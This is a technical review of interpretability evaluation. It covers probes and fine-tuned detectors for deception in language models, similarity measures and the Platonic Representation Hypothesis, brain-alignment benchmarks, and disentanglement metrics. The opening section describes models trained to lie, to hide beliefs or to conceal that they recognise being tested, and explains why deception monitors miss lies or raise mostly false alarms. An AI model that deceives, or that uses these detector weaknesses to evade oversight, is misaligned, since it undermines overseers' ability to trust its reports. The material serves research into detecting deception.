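A deception detector has to classify a whole reply, which may contain hundreds of tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts and averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of a reply. They wanted to detect strategic deception, or trying to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. In one test, a model played a trading bot that could trade illegally on inside information and then had to report to its manager.

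The way a detector combines token scores can greatly affect a reply's overall score. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, of which five score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The average is only 0.14, close to the 0.1 that a reply with no suspicious tokens would get. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, but an honest reply would also get 0.9 if just one of its tokens happened to score that high.

The choice of token affects ordinary probes too. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a language model's next move in a grid maze from its activations while it reasoned. One linear probe reached 75% accuracy at tokens where a separate method indicated that the model was likely to be processing directions, compared with 66% at random tokens and 25% by chance. A deception probe may therefore fail because it is applied to the wrong tokens, and one that succeeds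 on short test replies may do worse on long replies in which only a small part is relevant.

A detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Researchers often set it so that a fixed share of honest replies, such as 1%, triggers a false alarm, and then report the share of deceptive replies the detector catches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found an error in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%. The hypothesis that activations carry information about deception is still fairly well supported, but the detector misses about 27% of deceptive replies rather than about 4%.

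### Most alarms can be false

A 1% false-positive rate sounds low, but its consequences depend on how common deception is. Suppose a detector catches 96% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would give these results:

| Deceptive replies | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 480,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
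| 1 in 10 | 96,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,600 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 9,999 | 1% |

The first row is like a typical test set, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies. The last row could be closer to ordinary use, and there about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Catching more of the lies barely helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise 9,999 false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct.

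To show that a detector meets that standard, testers would need around 30,000 honest replies without a single false alarm, because zero false alarms on n honest replies shows only that the true rate is below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Those replies would also have to resemble the ones the detector will see in use. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common deception is.

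A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the last row, it reduces a million replies to about 10,000, among which deception is 95 times as common as in the full set. A second check could then examine those replies, since a single alarm is not proof that a model lied.

### Different kinds of lie

The calculation assumes that the detector works as well in use as it did in testing. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests this assumption with seven settings and replies from four open-weight models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of the settings. In one, a prompt instructs the model to deceive a user who asks whether a statement is correct. In the other, researchers fine-tuned models to answer yes-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a particular kind of phrase, such as a formal greeting.

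According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that both activation probes and a method that classifies a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of its settings. *Telling FIBS*, which draws on some of the same settings, reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and also catch deception that models don't put into words. These differing results suggest that a single accuracy figure for "lie detection" means little unless the kinds of lie tested are also reported.

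Comparing models is also difficult when the data for each contain different kinds of lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on instructed lies from Liars' Bench and tested them on three other kinds. The data covered all three for Llama, one for Gemma, and the other two for Mistral and Qwen. Each model's average would therefore depend on both the quality of its probe and how hard its lies were to detect.

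Detectors more powerful than probes can also fail to generalize to new types of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings from eight families of models, trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

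The detectors transferred to other kinds of lies when these superficially resembled the lies in their training data. Training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could handle pictures made of text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, because both involve pretending to lack an ability. But training on factual lies didn't help detect lies told while playing a role. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the typical form of each setting rather than a general sign of deceit.

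The research group EleutherAI took part in a July 2026 competition to build the best lie detector. A leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench ranked the 19 teams' detectors. Such a leaderboard can guide development, but certifying a detector for use would also require knowing its false-positive rate on real replies and how it handles lies that the leaderboard leaves out.

### When is a false statement a lie?

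A model that says something false may be mistaken. Most of this research counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. Researchers usually infer that belief from another conversation. In the instructed setting of Liars' Bench, for example, a reply counts as a lie if the prompt instructed the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

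Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give three reasons to doubt such labels, especially when the target is strategic deception:

- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name.
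- **The model may be playing a part.** One test casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered like a novelist, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. An actor who says false lines isn't trying to fool the audience.
- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to make it say otherwise. If it accepted what it was told, "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

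In another example, the prompt contained a dangerous question, a statement that a correct answer would help the user cause harm, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A rule based only on the letter would label this deception, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see what causes the behaviour. If a model misleads someone strategically, it should act differently when that person already knows the truth. They also consider the less demanding goal of detecting when a model knowingly says something false, whatever its reasons. This avoids the question of intent but still requires knowing what the model believes.

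Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a reply as a lie when it contradicted the model's earlier answer. When another model reviewed these labels using the full record of each case, about 25% of them changed. Many supposed lies told to agree with a user were probably random variation in the model's answers. A detector can therefore disagree with such labels without being wrong, and one that matches them may have learned to detect role-play or agreement with the user instead of lies.

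### Tests with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to build models whose lies are easier to verify. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believed that every user was female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form "allée". When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that the user was female and then said it had no information.

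They compared detectors on these models and on lies induced by a prompt. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

The two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on prompted lies. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The best of the three was a new probe that reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

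Any such test is somewhat circular, because to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie in some other way. The 13 models are therefore good evidence that earlier probes can fail on genuine lies, but researchers can't use them to measure how often a detector would catch lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help alongside other tools in an audit.

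Researchers can get around part of this problem by training a model to reveal a hidden state through a signal withheld from the detectors. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this for a different state, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They trained a version of Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On one safety benchmark, telling the model it was being evaluated raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94%, so the sign seems to respond to the idea of being tested.

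They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. Ten linear probes and two other kinds of interpretability method did not consistently beat chance. The researchers had built every method on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one, which made the test demanding in one respect. A probe trained directly on the sign might do better, but showing that it detected the model's recognition of a test, and not just its preparation to write a particular symbol, would require separate evidence.

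## Similarity measures and the claim that networks converge

A similarity measure compares the activations of two networks on the same inputs and gives one number for how alike they are. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require a researcher to name a property to test for in advance. Researchers have used such numbers to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, and to rank vision models by how much they resemble the brain. Both uses depend on knowing what score unrelated networks would get, which can be well above zero.

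### Two ways to compare networks

The fifth neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the networks may differ in width, the number of activations in a layer. Researchers therefore compare how the networks relate the inputs to one another. One popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the first network's activations, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. Y holds the second network's activations in the same form. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix between them. CKA is 1 if the two networks give the inputs the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale.

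Suppose two networks each have one activation, with these values for four pictures:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

After subtracting the averages, A's values are −3, −2, 2 and 3, and B's are −4, −1, 0 and 5. XᵀY is 29, XᵀX is 26 and YᵀY is 42, so CKA is 29² / (26 × 42) = 0.77.

The other measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and averages the share common to both. With k = 1, only the nearest neighbour counts. In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog and the lorry's is the car. But the dog's is the cat in A and the car in B, and the car's is the lorry in A and the dog in B. The neighbours match for two of the four pictures, so the score is 0.5.

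Moving the lorry in network B from 9 to 900 would lower CKA to 0.46, because CKA depends on all the distances. It wouldn't change any input's nearest neighbour, so it wouldn't affect the mutual nearest neighbours score, which depends only on which inputs are closest.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and captions are shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

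They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur together from ones that don't. In this world, the best such network gives two observations a similarity of

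log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. These probabilities are the same for images and descriptions, so networks trained on either learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

The empirical evidence came mainly from mutual nearest neighbours:

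- Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations.
- The researchers gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.
- Language models that were more similar to a vision model called DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.
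- More detailed captions increased the similarity between language and vision models.

However, the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a major difference. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a model's representation. That is a sensible reason to use a local measure, but it means the evidence for a shared model of reality came from a measure that ignores most of the distances in that model.

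### Why unrelated networks get high scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and each has d independent activations with variance 1. With n inputs, the expected CKA follows from three approximations:

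1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. It is zero on average, but its square is about n. There are d² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² ≈ d²n.
2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, which contribute dn² when squared. Its other entries, roughly d² of them, contribute about n each. So ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n, and the same is true of Y.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives

expected CKA ≈ d²n / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d)

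For 1,000 inputs and a width of 768, this is 768 / 1,768 = 0.43. Doubling the width raises it to 0.61, although the networks are still unrelated. (If the researcher also rescales the activations so that they are exactly uncorrelated in the sample, the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX vanish and the expected value at width 768 becomes 0.77.)

Real activations are correlated, so their chance level is usually lower than their width suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the chance level, √(p₁p₂) / (n − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' effective numbers of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. If most of the variation in each layer lies in about 50 directions, the chance level with 1,000 inputs is about 0.05, whatever the width.

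Mutual nearest neighbours hardly has this problem. If an input's neighbours in the two networks are unrelated, each of its k neighbours in the first network has a k / (n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in the second, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected score is 10 / 999, or about 0.01, for networks of any width.

The second problem is that comparing deeper networks gives more chances of a high score by luck. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600. If one unrelated pair has a 5% chance of exceeding some score, the best of 20 independent pairs has a 64% chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than the number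 of pairs, but it still grows with depth. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

### The permutation correction

Their correction measures the chance level directly by breaking the link between images and captions. For two networks, it works like this:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
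2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Recalculate all the similarities and record the highest score again.
4. Repeat the last two steps several hundred times.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the score 95% of the way up as the threshold, τ.
6. Calculate the corrected score, which is zero if T is below the threshold:

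corrected score = (T − τ) / (1 − τ)

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if it is 0.4. Shuffling changes neither network's width, depth or internal correlations, so the threshold includes their effects. Both networks keep their trained weights and only the pairing is random, unlike in a null model that uses a randomly initialised network.

Researchers need to shuffle before taking the maximum. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, the scores for pure noise still rose with depth. The method also assumes that the image–caption pairs are interchangeable. If the data came in groups, such as several photographs of one building, researchers would have to preserve those groups when shuffling.

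### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
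| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Its figures cover a smaller set of models.)

The trend in measures of shared neighbours was almost unchanged, while the trends in global measures shrank or disappeared. A version of CKA sensitive only to very short distances showed no significant similarity for most pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

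This is a smaller change to the original hypothesis than it may seem. The correction removed little of Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which came from comparing neighbours. All 204 pairs also remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do share some global structure. The correction mainly weakened the evidence that this structure becomes more similar as models improve, though a correlation of 0.45 remained. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement, since global convergence would imply local convergence. They add that similarity has no true scale to compare with, so their results show whether there is evidence of convergence but do not prove convergence.

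### Is global convergence still possible?

Two later papers defend some form of global convergence, though neither is by the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, the researchers linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest possible total link length, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with the models' capability after the permutation correction. The trend weakened when the researchers required the lengths of the links to match too.

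The spanning-tree result is only partly independent of the nearest-neighbour result, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour comparison.

Shi and colleagues make a stronger objection to the correction itself. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers where the chance level is highest, which may not be the layers that match. Suppose a small model scores 0.3 and its highest chance level is 0.1, while a large model scores 0.4 and has one layer with a chance level of 0.3. If these chance levels are the thresholds, the corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model looks less similar. But if its score of 0.4 came from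 a layer with a chance level of 0.1, correcting that layer alone would give 0.33.

They calculated how CKA changed with size in four families of language models, using rank correlations:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. They also found that it changed the trend in an unbiased version of CKA by at most 0.06. Such a small change makes sense because this version's chance level is already zero, but it is hard to reconcile with the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues reported across all their models.

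The objection shows only that the correction could hide global convergence. Choosing the maximum may also not be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues predicted that correcting each pair of layers before choosing the maximum would preserve LLaMA-1's trend, but the trend came out at −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. A routine step in preparing the activations, which limits extreme values, mattered even more. Leaving it out changed the trend in BLOOMZ's middle layers from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours. Even the trend that survived the permutation correction can therefore depend on details unrelated to convergence.

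Neighbour scores computed on a small collection may not measure local similarity. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, which can include pictures that aren't very similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the same images with much larger collections. The neighbour score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. With more cars in the collection, for example, a car's nearest neighbour might be one in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model.

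A score of 0.008 is still at least about 800 times what chance would give, and the score stayed stable when the researchers always used the nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad categories and much less on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer went with greater similarity to DINOv2. They kept the vision model fixed, so better vision models might change this result.

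Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't rule out that the networks track only a correlate of the feature in question. For example, two networks that had both learned to recognise cows by the grass around them would score as very similar.

### Testing the measures themselves

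If CKA and nearest-neighbour measures give different results, researchers need a way to judge which to trust. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, proposed two requirements. A measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it doesn't respond to changes that don't. The second requirement is a form of discriminant evidence.

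They varied the representations, for example by changing the random seed, using a different layer, or deleting the directions along which the activations vary least. They then checked whether representations with lower similarity scores also differed more in function, such as in probe accuracy.

CKA was not sensitive enough. It hardly changed until the researchers had deleted most of the directions, although probes lost accuracy sooner. This is because CKA squares the entries of XᵀX, so a direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much, but a probe may need the lower-variance direction. PWCCA, a measure from another family, was not specific enough, because it changed a lot with the random seed. Procrustes, the oldest of the three methods, did surprisingly well, but in some settings every measure failed.

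Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, turned this approach into a benchmark with 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It has six tests:

1. **Accuracy.** Are two models less similar if their accuracy differs more?
2. **Outputs.** Are they less similar if their individual predictions differ more?
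3. **Random labels.** Can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models that memorised random ones?
4. **Shortcuts.** Can it separate models by how far they rely on an artificial clue to the answer that the researchers added to the training data?
5. **Augmentation.** Can it separate models by how much their training data included altered copies of the examples?
6. **Layers.** Are neighbouring layers of a network more similar than distant ones?

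No measure was the best across all the tests and types of data, so a researcher can't assume that the measure that ranks highest overall suits a new question. The results are more useful for choosing a measure for a particular purpose, such as detecting whether two models rely on the same shortcut.

The last four tests resemble known-answer tests, but the first two are less reliable. Two networks can give the same outputs and work very differently inside, like the two networks that drew the same skull, and a measure that correctly reported this difference would score worse. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that differences in output may come from the final classifier and not from the representation. The tests also compare models trained on the same kind of data, so a good result doesn't validate a measure for comparing images with captions.

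### Ranking models by similarity to the brain

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018 to compare how closely vision models resemble the brain, and it became a public leaderboard. They showed the same images to models and macaque monkeys, then fitted a regression to predict the monkeys' neural responses from a model's activations. The neural score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on new images, adjusted for noise in the recordings. They averaged the neural scores for two regions of the visual system with a score for how closely the model's pattern of mistakes matched people's.

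In the original results, models that were more accurate on ImageNet generally had higher Brain-Scores, but the relationship weakened among models above about 70% accuracy. This suggests that the two leaderboards measure partly different things. Brain-Score uses only one of many possible definitions of similarity, so the result doesn't show that it measures similarity to the brain in any general sense.

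In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) compared models with brain recordings using several similarity measures. These included regression and representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two systems order pairs of images by similarity in the same way. The choice of measure changed both the ranking of the models and which layer best matched each brain region. This is a more serious problem than in the ImageNet experiment, where the ranking was fairly stable. Anyone who claims that one model is the most brain-like therefore needs to justify preferring one measure or show that the model also leads on the others.

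Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good predictions don't justify inferring similar mechanisms. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs. An elephant has both a distinctive shape and distinctive skin, so a model that recognises it by texture could predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Adding more photographs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. They argue that researchers should run controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, for example by putting an elephant's skin on a picture of a cat, and check whether models and people respond in the same way. They say that, by this standard, current networks explain very few findings from research on human vision.

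DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), who include some of Brain-Score's creators, replied that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model and that Brain-Score can include controlled experiments as additional tests. Adding these experiments would answer part of the objection, as long as their results are reported separately. If a leaderboard averages them with many tests on ordinary photographs, a model could still rank first while failing the experiments designed to show how it recognises objects.

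## Disentanglement metrics tested on cases with known answers

When researchers generate a dataset themselves, they know the factors that produced each example and can compare a network's representation with them. In dSprites, a standard image dataset, each image shows one simple object, and the factors are its shape, size, rotation and position. A representation is disentangled if it keeps such factors separate, so that enlarging the object changes one activation and moving it changes another. Researchers hoped that disentangled representations would be easier to interpret and would let networks learn new tasks from fewer examples, so they needed a metric to find out which training methods produce them.

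### Why unlabelled data aren't enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose two independent factors, x and y, follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. Now define

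u = (x + y) / √2 and v = (x − y) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same distribution as x and y, so a world generated from u and v could produce the same images as one generated from x and y. A network that separated x from y would be disentangled in one world and entangled in the other, and no one could tell from the images which world is real. The proof covers independent factors with any continuous distribution. Methods can still succeed in practice if they exploit some structure in real data.

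Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and scored them with six metrics. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in scores on average, and the method and its main setting together accounted for 59%. The rest came from the random seed.

Five of the metrics were correlated with one another, strongly on three datasets and mildly on the other four. This agreement was too weak for one metric to replace another. The researchers chose a method and setting by its score, then retrained it with a new seed. The retrained model matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same metric and dataset, but only 62.6% of the time on a different metric.

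A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), describes two models that look about equally disentangled. They scored 0.66 and 0.33 on the mutual information gap but 0.77 and 0.94 on DCI disentanglement, so the two metrics ranked them in opposite orders. The mutual information gap is lower when a factor is spread over several activations, while DCI disentanglement is lower when one activation responds to several factors.

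Higher scores went with better accuracy on later tasks for some datasets but not others. Models trained on higher-scoring representations didn't reliably learn from fewer examples. The researchers measured this by dividing accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000. However, few of the representation models were well disentangled, and the task was to predict the factors themselves, which may not require separating them. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver works out a rule from a grid of pictures. They trained 3,600 reasoning models on representations from 360 encoders and found that disentangled representations helped the models learn from fewer examples. The value of a high score therefore seems to depend on the task.

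### Three metrics

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the metrics themselves. They concentrated on three, which compare the true factors with a representation's codes, meaning its individual numbers:

- *Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).* Calculate the correlation between every factor and every code, ignoring its sign. Match factors with codes one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and average over the pairs.
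- *R².* Train a probe, usually linear, to predict each factor from all the codes together, and average the R² values.
- *DCI disentanglement.* Train a probe to predict each factor, and record how important each code is to each prediction. A code scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Average over the codes, giving more weight to important ones.

The DCI score of a single code is

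1 − H(p) / ln d

where d is the number of factors, p is how the code's importance is divided among them, and H is the entropy of that division. With two factors, a code whose importance is split 90% to 10% scores 0.53.

MCC is the most common of the three. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers in the two fields that use these metrics most, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

The three metrics can disagree completely, even in a simple case. Suppose x and y are independent factors with the same variance, and the importances for DCI are the weights of a linear probe:

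| Codes | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x and −y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 0.8y and 0.8x + y | 0.78 | 1 | 0.01 |
| x only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, R² is perfect because a probe can unmix the codes. A perfect R² is therefore good evidence that the codes kept all the information, but it doesn't show that they keep the factors separate. In the third row, y is missing, but neither MCC nor DCI penalizes this, because MCC averages only over matched pairs and DCI gives no weight to a factor that no code predicts.

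### Codes built by formula

A low score from a trained network may mean that either the training or the metric failed. Joshi and colleagues therefore calculated the codes by formula instead of training encoders. They usually drew 1,000 samples of five factors and then, for example, rescaled each factor or mixed them all. The correct answer was known in each case, so any error came from the metric.

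*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) had already reported tests of this kind. When the codes were a rotation of the factors, so that each code mixed several factors, DCI disentanglement was 0.40, while the BetaVAE score, another metric that Locatello and colleagues compared, was 0.96.

**Correlated factors.** MCC can be very high for mixed codes if the factors are correlated. For the mixed codes in the table, if x and y have a correlation of ρ, MCC is

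(1 + 0.8ρ) / √(1.64 + 1.6ρ)

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.78 when the correlation ρ between x and y is 0, and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9, although the codes are the same mixtures of x and y in both cases. The MCC rises because a mixture of x and y is nearly equal to either one when the two are nearly equal. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC for entangled codes reached 0.97.

DCI disentanglement fell almost to zero even with moderate mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as an error because the codes still contained all the information. A near-zero score is reasonable for measuring whether the factors are separate, but it makes mixed codes hard to distinguish from useless ones.

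Correlation also makes R² misleading if researchers use it to check that a code contains only one factor. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, trained a network to produce a code for one of three causally related factors. They then corrupted the code by mixing in the other two:

| | R², intended factor | R², second factor | R², third factor | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
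| Original code | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Corrupted code | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The original code predicts the other factors well only because they are correlated with the intended one. Mixing those factors into the code lowered their R². T-MEX, a metric proposed by Yao and colleagues, avoids this problem by testing whether a code still depends on each factor once the others are held fixed, which provides discriminant evidence. It counts the tests that contradict the intended pattern, so 0 is best. The corrupted code failed two of the three tests every time. Codes with worse T-MEX scores also gave more biased estimates of a causal effect.

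**Missing and redundant factors.** A representation can leave out a factor without losing any information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature (T), resistance (R), current (I) and voltage (V). Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

V = IR

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is how quickly it changes with temperature. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20°C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45°C the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amps gives 11 volts. Temperature and current determine everything else, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom. Codes for T and I alone would lose nothing, while codes for T and R would lose the current. An ideal metric would give full marks only to codes for T and I.

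MCC can't capture this distinction. With ten independent factors, it stayed at 1.0 even when nine of them had no code, while R² fell to about 0.1.

The evidence on DCI disentanglement is inconsistent. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the score stays perfect even when nine of ten factors are lost, because the missing factors drop out of the weighted average. But in their experiment with independent factors, the score declined steadily as they removed factors. One possible reason is that common software rescales the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, even one that the codes can't predict. If a single code remained for ten factors, it would then seem equally important for all ten and would score 0 instead of 1. Reporting R² as well would reveal the loss whether or not the score fell.

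R² and DCI disentanglement handled simple redundancy correctly. When one factor depended on only one other, as resistance depends on temperature, both scores stayed near 1 after the researchers omitted the dependent factor. When a factor depended on two others, as voltage does, no metric could distinguish the harmless omission of that factor from a harmful omission.

**More codes than factors.** A representation may use several codes for one factor, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. MCC matches each factor with a single code, so it fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to 0.65 with ten, even though the codes together still determined every factor. DCI disentanglement could instead be too high. For codes that mixed all the factors, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to 0.80 with ten.

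### Noisy and misspecified metrics

Random codes that have nothing to do with the factors should score zero. With few samples, MCC gives them much more, because it picks the best match for each factor from all the codes. If there are m codes and n samples, a chance correlation is typically about 1/√n, and the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n)

For 1,000 codes and 100 samples, the formula gives √(2 × 6.91 / 100), or about 0.37. Simulated scores were higher than this formula predicts. With half as many codes as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83.

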